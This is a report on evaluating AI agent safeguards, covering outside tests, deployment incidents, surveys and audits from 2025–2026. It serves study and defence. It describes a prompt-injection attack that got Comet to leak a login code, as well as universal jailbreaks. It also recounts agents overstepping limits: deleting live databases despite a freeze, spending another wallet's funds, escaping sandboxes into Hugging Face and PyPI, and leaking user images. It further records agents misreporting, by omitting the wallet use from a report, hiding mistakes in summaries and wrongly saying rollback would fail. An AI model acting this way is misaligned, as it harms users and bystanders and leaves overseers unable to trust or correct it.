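Later in 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier than leading US ones to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their downloadable weights, not through DeepSeek's own service. The finding therefore applies best to companies that download the models and build their own agents. DeepSeek's service may have had filters that CAISI did not test.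 CAISI's choice of target was not politically neutral, whatever the quality of its tests. It is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in writing software exploits and ten attempts to take over a small simulated company network. Kimi K3 took over the network once, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this kind of work. For the US models in the comparison, the institutes had the safeguards switched off to measure full ability, so the assessment gives direct evidence about Moonshot's guardrails but none about OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

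Outside tests can also reveal behaviour that a developer's own figures don't show. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to get around a block by its Auto-review feature. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the targets were people who maintain open-source projects. Both results can be right, because a model may obey an explicit block and still exceed its task when nothing blocks it. On 9 September, OpenAI had already added a caution to Astra's card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

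Institutes often test agents under conditions that no customer would have. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers cyber tests in which the institute gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions, some of them directed at real people and organisations. These results don't give a failure rate for products on sale, but they show that realistic testing can harm bystanders, which limits what a careful tester will try.

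UK AISI came closer to testing a product in April 2026, when it put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, OpenClaw identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, all without breaking out of the sandbox. A deployer that relies on a sandbox to stop an agent from acting on other systems should also check what the agent can learn inside it. OpenClaw is unusually easy to test because anyone can run the real code without asking the developer, though another deployer's settings may differ from UK AISI's.

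UK AISI has also measured how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's refusals across many forbidden requests. That time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, Computer Weekly reports. But in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours skilled testers needed may be a poor guide to how much work an attack takes now.

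### The case of Perplexity Comet

In July 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of Brave, tested the version of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, that customers use. Brave makes a rival browser and was building its own agent. *Agentic Browser Security* demonstrates an attack that began when a user asked Comet to summarize a page on which an attacker had left instructions. Comet read a login code in the user's email and posted it where the attacker could see it, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing beyond asking for the summary, so no approval gate blocked the attack.

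Chaikin and Sahib give no success rate for the attack, but one demonstration proves that it was possible in that version, which is most of what a user needs to know about a flaw this serious. Their recommendations include having a browser agent always ask the user right before it sends an email.

It took longer to establish whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
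| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw |
| 27 July | Perplexity makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is gone |
| 20 August | Brave publishes, then finds on further testing that the fix is still not complete |

Brave disclosed another weakness in Comet on 21 October, after notifying Perplexity on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, could not tell from Brave's post whether the companies had fixed the flaws. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety results for Comet, so the blog of Brave, a competitor, was one of the better public sources on how Comet's guardrails performed. These findings are more than a year old and do not describe Comet as it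 is now.

Cloudflare, which protects websites and sells tools for blocking bots, tested a different Perplexity product, the service that answers questions from the web. For *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare set up several new sites that no search engine had listed. It closed them to all bots using robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors to stay away, and blocked the crawlers that Perplexity declares. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites. Cloudflare says that when it blocked the declared crawlers, requests came from software disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that it saw 3 to 6 million such requests a day across the web. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped.

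TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Perplexity said Cloudflare had attributed other companies' traffic to it. Perplexity said the requests came from BrowserBase, an outside browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. If that is correct, at most 1.5 per cent of the traffic was Perplexity's and Cloudflare greatly overstated the scale. But it would not explain how Perplexity could answer questions about sites that had blocked it.

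Perplexity's other reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), does explain it. It distinguishes bots that index the web from assistants that serve a person's immediate needs. Cloudflare's testers had asked about the sites, so on this view each visit was made on behalf of a user. The remaining dispute is whether a site's ban on bots applies to an agent acting for a user, and no experiment can settle that. Cloudflare did show that a developer can choose to comply, since OpenAI did. Cloudflare also notes that ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, which lets a site recognise it.

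### Amazon's lawsuit

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a similar question about Comet itself, and won a preliminary injunction, since overturned, that kept Comet's assistant out of its store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet's agent as a normal Chrome browser after the two companies had agreed to pause shopping by agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) says that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would let Amazon recognise the agent.

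On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, applies to agents. The judges held that, on the facts before them, the person using Comet, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet may therefore shop on Amazon for now, but the ruling concerned only the injunction, and the lawsuit can continue in the lower court.

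The court accepted a description of an agent much like the one Perplexity had given Cloudflare, as a tool that its user operates. It did not examine whether Comet asks for confirmation before buying something or resists being tricked by a forged page. A website also has to recognise an agent with weak guardrails before it can block it, and Amazon's complaint is partly that it could not recognise Comet.

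### Why some controls are hard to test from outside

None of the tests above measured how quickly an agent stops, whether a forged passport passes an identity check, or how long an account stays open after its user breaks a usage policy. Outsiders could test some of these controls more fully than others.

| Control | What a tester can do with an ordinary account | What needs the company's agreement |
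|---|---|---|
| Injection defences and approval gates | Attack their own agent, if the terms allow it | Remove one layer at a time to see which one worked |
| User's stop button | Stop a harmless task and count later actions | Nothing |
| Provider's halt or suspension | Nothing safe or lawful | Trigger one and time it |
| Identity check | Go through it honestly | Apply with false papers |
| Usage policy | See whether the agent refuses a request | Break the policy deliberately and see when the account closes |

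The stop button is the easiest control for outsiders to test. A researcher could have an agent write the time to a file on their own server every second, press stop, and check the last entry to see when the agent stopped. Repeating the test after the agent has started a second program would show whether that program stops too. The test harms nobody and needs no special access, and most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index have a documented stop control.

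Customer restrictions are the hardest for outsiders to test, because a tester has to behave like an abuser to find out whether a company catches abusers. A tester who submits a forged passport may commit a crime, whatever the motive. Even repeatedly asking an agent to break the rules probably violates the terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to get around safeguards.

The company may then close the account. This shows that a person or an automated system noticed the testing, but the tester seldom learns what gave them away and has to stop before collecting enough data to calculate a rate. Results can also be skewed without a ban. After a few hundred attacks, a tester's account presumably looks high-risk to OpenAI, which can make Astra refuse more of its requests. The tester would then record more refusals than an attacker with a new account would get.

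Another obstacle is that products change during testing. Cloudflare predicted that the behaviour it observed would change once it published its post, and Perplexity altered Comet within two days of Brave's report. Even without an update, a model may respond differently to the same attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works half the time will fail half of single attempts and five times in a row in about 3 per cent of cases, so one failed attempt after a fix is very weak evidence that the fix worked.

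An outsider also sees only the result of the provider's controls. If an agent declines to pay a forged invoice, its training may have worked, a classifier may have removed the hidden instruction, or a second model may have blocked the payment. The difference matters to a company that plans to use the same model in another product. Outsiders cannot tell how good a provider's monitoring is for the same reason. UK AISI has a team that stress-tests the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, but a tester without those companies' cooperation would not see the monitors' alerts.

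### What bug bounties and safe harbours permit

A bug bounty gives outsiders permission to attack a product and pays them for the flaws they report. The same arrangement without payment is usually called a vulnerability disclosure programme. More than half of the products in the AI Agent Index had one or the other. The permission covers only what the company lists, and many programmes come from ordinary software security. They reward a bug that exposes another customer's files, but they may exclude reports of getting a model to do something it should refuse. Prompt injection is hard to classify because the flaw is in the model's behaviour but the damage looks like a break-in. In September 2025 UK AISI, working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explored how far established methods of disclosing software flaws could work for AI safeguards.

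Bounties are good at finding flaws but a poor measure of safety, because participants look for one success and have no reason to record how many attempts failed. Gray Swan could calculate success rates because its platform logged every attempt. Programmes also often ask researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company has fixed it, or permanently, so buyers may never hear of it. Brave published its findings after notifying Perplexity, so anyone can trace the incomplete fixes to Comet.

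A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Some also promise not to close researchers' accounts, which matters more to those whose work depends on access. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for security research done in good faith. Companies can still sue, as Amazon did, but they have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A researcher who attacks only their own account and data would rarely cause a loss that large.

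These safe harbour promises protect agent testers less well because testing an agent usually involves several companies. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Comet asks before buying something on Amazon. The test has to use Amazon's site, but a safe harbour from Perplexity would not bind Amazon. If the Ninth Circuit's reasoning applies, the researcher is the one accessing the site, so any legal claim over that access might be against the researcher instead of Perplexity. A tester can avoid the problem by building an imitation shop, but the developer can then fairly object that the agent was never tested on a real one.

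## What incidents and surveys of deployers show

Coding agents have accidentally wiped companies' live databases. Such incidents provide evidence of which controls were on, who noticed the harm, and how long the agent kept going. Outsiders can seldom get this evidence by testing. They cannot, for example, lawfully wipe a live database to learn which control would have prevented it.

In most of the best-documented incidents with commercial agents, the agent deleted data. Several others happened inside OpenAI and Anthropic, during training or tests in which models had fewer safeguards than the products customers use, so they are weaker evidence about those products.

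### Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a code freeze and told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

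Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback feature that undoes database changes as well as code edits. The agent told Lemkin that rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reports. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent was an unreliable source of information about its own controls. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

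Nine months later, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. A language model wrote the OECD's summary, so the details may be inaccurate. If the nine-second figure is right, no stop control that waits for a person would have saved the data, and PocketOS needed backups that the agent could not reach.

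The Codex deletions of July 2026 can be compared more closely with what the developer had promised. OpenAI's documentation says that Codex in its "Auto" preset can edit files and run commands in its working folder, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. In April, OpenAI had added Auto-review, in which a second agent takes over those approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presented it as an alternative to Full Access mode, which removes the interruptions but reduces oversight. OpenAI also trained its Codex models to avoid destroying data. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous operation.

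Soon after GPT-5.6 came out, developers complained that it had deleted their files, and one lost nearly everything on a Mac. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied on 16 July that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened in Full Access mode with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's home folder, so that it could use a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

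This explanation suggests that the sandbox and Auto-review usually prevent such accidents. However, it covers only the cases that users reported, and "most commonly" means that some may have happened in other ways. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions that developers also lost entire production databases, which a mistake about a home folder does not obviously explain. OpenAI said it would steer users towards safer settings, add safeguards and publish a full post-mortem.

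OpenAI had also warned in the model's system card that the model may take destructive actions instead of asking the user, and it says that instructions to be especially persistent make this worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. A user who had read the card would have had good reason to leave the sandbox on.

Complaints about Codex have continued with newer models. In an unverified report on its public issue tracker, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger says a run with GPT-6 Sol cost more than $10,000.

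### Agents in OpenAI's research environment

Two other OpenAI incidents often appear in lists alongside the deletions, but both involved research agents, not products that customers were using.

Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that on 26 June 2026, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was in internal training. Its task was to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and publish some code on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no market value. Publishing the code required a small fee in that currency, but OpenAI had not provided a funded wallet or allowed the model to spend from any it might find.

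The model first tried and failed to get test currency from the services that give it out free. It then generated accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use in public, checked 362 addresses and paid the fee from one that held enough. Its recorded reasoning included the question of permission and the conclusion that the funds were abandoned and worthless. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) adds that the model's final report didn't mention that it had used somebody else's account.

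Nobody stopped the model, and OpenAI discovered the spending 91 days later, on 25 September, while reviewing old activity. It published its account in mid-October. OpenAI says its monitoring now covers all traffic and alerts security staff if a model reaches the live internet.

The loss was trivial, but a similarly incomplete report from an invoice agent would matter a great deal. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary could approve a payment made with the wrong account, whereas the action trace would show which account was used. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* describes an earlier disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol had put instructions into task summaries to hide mistakes from users.

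In the other incident, research agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. OpenAI had said that it removes names, metadata and contact details from such data before training, lets consumers opt out, and does not train on business customers' data, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. None of these controls stops an agent that has access to an image from sending it elsewhere.

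OpenAI disclosed the leak on 25 September (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*), but did not say when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people. The links were unlisted, and the hosts removed most of the images. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), OpenAI said it could not notify the users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from matching the images to them again. The anonymisation that prevents notification probably also reduced the harm.

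OpenAI published these accounts after outsiders exposed another incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A few days later Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Voluntary disclosure is more convincing when outsiders can find what a company leaves out, as they did here.

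### Tests that reached real systems

The intrusion into Hugging Face happened during cybersecurity tests, not commercial use. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access, but let them install software through a package server that was connected to the internet. The agents found flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

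| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the package server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds the server |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
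| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role |

About eight weeks passed between the early sighting and the stop. The people who handled the outage in July did not realize the messages were significant, so they fixed the server and restarted the tests. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning in many training runs, but had not extended it to these tests.

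The agents were also working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test set, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some agents had found the correct answer days earlier but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader required more. A deployer could create a milder version of this problem by telling an invoice agent to clear every invoice by Friday without giving it an acceptable way to leave one unpaid.

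The incident does not show how often Codex or ChatGPT agent would do the same. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its test partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

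In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then used. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular was watching the test closely enough to remove it themselves.

Anthropic later revised part of its first account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, largely because Claude's written reasoning referred to a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had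 missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents.

### Who noticed, and when

| Incident | Who noticed | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | The user | Short | The agent had finished |
| Codex deletions | Users | Short | The agents had finished |
| Test-network wallet | OpenAI, in a later review | 91 days | The agent had finished |
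| 53 images | OpenAI, in a later review | Not disclosed | Hosts removed most images |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face; separately OpenAI | 8 days for OpenAI, from the first code run there | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Claude, first three incidents | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to three or four months | Test runs ended; in one, the model stopped attacking |
| Claude, fourth incident | Anthropic, in a later review | About seven months | The test run ended |

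People noticed the deletions quickly because their files were gone. When nothing visibly broke, problems often went unnoticed for months. If an invoice agent pays a forger, how quickly anyone notices could depend on how soon the real supplier complains.

The Hugging Face incident was the only one in which the developer stepped in while the agents were still causing harm. The deletions probably happened too fast for a developer to step in, but the Claude runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene.

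Several relevant controls existed but were not running, because the Codex users had turned theirs off and the AI companies had left theirs out of the tests. Anthropic later found that the misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and that the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own replays of known incidents.

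A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. In one replay, Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the targets were simulated.

### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect cases like these so that others can learn from them. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, ITWeb reported in October 2026. They include deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and agents interfering with shutdown controls. The AI Incident Database covers incidents involving any kind of AI, such as a car killing a pedestrian or a facial recognition system leading to a wrongful arrest. It has more than 1,000 reports, and anyone can submit one.

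Both depend on somebody reporting what happened. A company that loses a database may prefer to restore it quietly, and a user may never realise that an agent caused the loss. Reports can also be hard to confirm. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says that the Replit agent "reportedly" deleted the data, which is sensible wording because the evidence is mainly a customer's posts and press coverage.

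Other collections use different rules and get different totals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. That definition would exclude the $HOME deletions if, as OpenAI says, they were honest mistakes. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* requires a source and an exact quotation for each event and counts only those it can verify. AIMultiple's catalogue, which includes attacks on agents and older chatbot failures, has 104 incidents for 2025 alone, more than three times as many as the Vienna database has since 2022.

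The totals also depend on how much each company discloses. Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, 18 from METR's own tests, and two from companies that reported anonymously. These counts don't show how often one company's agents misbehave compared with another's. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

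The 30 incidents in the Vienna database are therefore not enough to calculate how often incidents occur. If agents had carried out 3 million tasks since 2022, the rate would be one incident per 100,000 tasks, but if they had carried out 3 billion, it would be one per 100 million. If the database had captured only one incident in a hundred, both rates would be a hundred times too low. It is also unclear how to count incidents, because the 53 images could count as one incident or 53.

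Anthropic's first review is unusual in reporting both the number of harmful runs and the total number of runs. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But most of the 141,006 runs may never have had internet access, so the rate among runs that could have attacked a real system was probably higher. The model was also told to break into something in these tests, so the rate cannot be applied to agents doing other work, such as paying invoices.

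### What deployers report about their controls

Surveys show which controls companies say they have, even if those companies have never had an incident. In October 2026 Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs, published a survey of 900 technology leaders. Six per cent, or about 54 people, said they could revoke an agent's access everywhere within an hour.

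The words "everywhere" and "within an hour" make this a demanding test. A company that can cut off an agent's email and bank access in five minutes, but needs a day to find an old password in a forgotten system, would be counted among the other 94 per cent. The one-hour limit is also arbitrary, and a shutdown that took an hour would have been far too slow for PocketOS.

Gravitee has a commercial interest in a low figure, because companies that feel unprepared are more likely to buy its products, but that doesn't make the figure wrong. With a random sample of 900, sampling error would be only about 1.6 percentage points either way. The larger risks are in who agrees to answer and how the questions are worded. Respondents can also make the figure too high, since a technology leader who has never tried to revoke an agent's access may assume it would be quick.

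The consultancy BCG found that 23 per cent of companies had monitoring or logging. The figure includes companies that store logs nobody reads as well as those that watch their agents live, so the share with live monitoring could be much lower. The figure is also less informative if the sample includes companies that do not use agents, since they have nothing to monitor. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it too may gain from showing that companies need help. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so together they do not show that more companies can watch their agents than can stop them.

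Forrester, which sells research and advice, has less of a stake in any particular agent control. In its Security Survey 2026, 49 per cent of security decision-makers named agentic AI as a concern, ITWeb reports, but a company's level of concern doesn't show how good its controls are. ITWeb also cites Gartner's prediction that at least 70 per cent of organisations using agents in production will have a significant incident by 2029, partly because of inadequate controls. Surveys of current controls cannot confirm this prediction.

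National statistics offices already ask large samples of businesses whether they use AI, and they have no commercial interest in agent controls. They could add a question that companies can answer from their records, such as when they last revoked an agent's access as a drill and how many minutes it took. A company that had never run a drill could not give a figure, even if its technology leader felt confident.

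## What auditors with inside access can establish

When a buyer asks for proof that an agent's controls work, the developer often provides a compliance certificate. Earning one is harder than writing a good help page because the developer has to let outsiders examine its internal procedures, but those outsiders seldom test the agent itself.

### What compliance certificates cover

SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (Pierce 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated as the company described over a period of time. SOC 2 is technically a report that the company can share with customers, not a certificate, according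 to arc42's *SOC 2*.

A Type 2 report could cover an approval gate. The accountants might sample payments above 50,000 and check that each has a recorded approval. But the company largely decides which controls to include, and these usually cover things like staff logins, backups and code changes. Processing integrity, the category closest to what an invoice agent does, is optional. Even if every sampled payment passed, that would show only that somebody clicked "approve", and a supervisor can approve a forged invoice. A buyer should therefore ask for the full report and check whether its system description covers the agent and the control in question.

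An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how a company identifies information security risks, chooses measures against them and reviews the results. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers much the same for AI. That standard focuses on organisational practices and processes, whereas the EU AI Act targets individual AI systems, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its "AI management process", which applies to a listed set of services. AWS tells customers that they do not become certified by association, so a company that builds an agent on one of those services cannot claim the certificate as its own.

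A developer could follow an excellent procedure for deciding whether its agent needs a stop button, build one that fails, and still hold all three documents. The documents are useful mainly for judging whether the developer looks after customer data.

### What each kind of access can settle

An auditor can examine the controls themselves by using the product, reading documents and interviewing staff, studying logs, or looking inside the model.

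| Access | Guardrails | Monitoring and stop controls | Customer restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the product, with permission to attack it | How often attacks succeed with each layer on or off | How long a halt takes | Whether a fictitious company gets approved |
| Documents and interviews | Which guardrails should be on, and who can turn them off | Who may order a halt, and when | The criteria for approval |
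| Logs and other records | Whether the approval gate ran, and how quickly people approved | Share of traffic monitored; time from alert to halt | How many applicants the company refused |
| Model internals | Signs that the model behaves well only when it suspects a test | Signs that its written reasoning leaves something out | Almost nothing |

Auditors who have a company's permission avoid several obstacles that outside testers face. Even at the lowest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, they can turn the company's safety classifiers on and off. They could send an invoice agent the same forged invoice with the classifiers on and then off, and learn whether the classifiers or the model's training prevented the payment.

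Documents and interviews are weak evidence of what happens in practice, but they can reveal confusion with little effort. When one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet in September 2026, staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped automatically. An auditor might have discovered this uncertainty beforehand by asking a few of them.

Logs are usually the best evidence on stop controls. To check OpenAI's claim that Control Room stops model output within 35 seconds, an auditor could compare the time of each halt order with the time of the last output that followed. If the auditor checked 60 halts and all met the limit, the true share of slow halts in similar conditions would probably be below 5 per cent. Logs can also show whether supervisors review actions before approving them. For example, a supervisor who approved 40 payments in two minutes was not reading the invoices.

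Model internals are the trained parameters and the activity they produce as the model runs. An auditor hardly needs access to these internals to test a stop button or an identity check, because those work outside the model.

An auditor might need permission from the model provider, the agent developer and the machinery maker to trace a single payment made by the machinery maker's invoice agent.

### METR's review of four companies

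Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusual access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Each company shared its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. The assessment period lasted four weeks.

METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a deployment of significant scale could not have stayed hidden from an active investigation by the company or survived a high-priority effort to stop it. These findings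 are evidence about the companies' ability to halt their own agents, but METR did not examine the approval gates in Codex or Claude Code as a customer would use them.

The four companies had no right to approve the report, an arrangement METR describes as an improvement on some earlier ones. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response. However, each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

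Each company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether other companies started alongside these four and then left, perhaps because they expected an embarrassing result.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, but the report gives buyers no ranking of the companies' agents.

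### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR had a narrower task after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared ten days later. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

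METR and OpenAI agreed that the report would address seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they concealed anything or worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. They agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The report therefore gives a detailed independent account of what the agents did, but does not explain why nobody stopped them sooner.

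Spending longer on site gave METR more evidence. If it had left after the planned two days, it would have had to rely on about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records for the third visit, chosen by a broader search and including some from the first set. To check whether these were complete, METR took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and tried to find the action that produced each. It concluded that its records covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although parts of many individual records were missing.

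METR could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and asked for further data, which OpenAI supplied on several occasions.

The records were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had taken part in the incident, though in a much smaller role than the main model. METR reports that its analysis agents made errors it did not notice for some time. The records were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of them. METR found no larger falsification but could not rule it out.

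OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 snippets, so METR paraphrased others. METR doesn't mention any right for OpenAI to block the report, but the power to redact was nearly as strong because almost all the evidence was non-public. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

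### How much agent traffic OpenAI monitors

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Their access was deeper than in the four-company review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and, unlike in the four-company review, the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

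In both reviews, METR found weaknesses in monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

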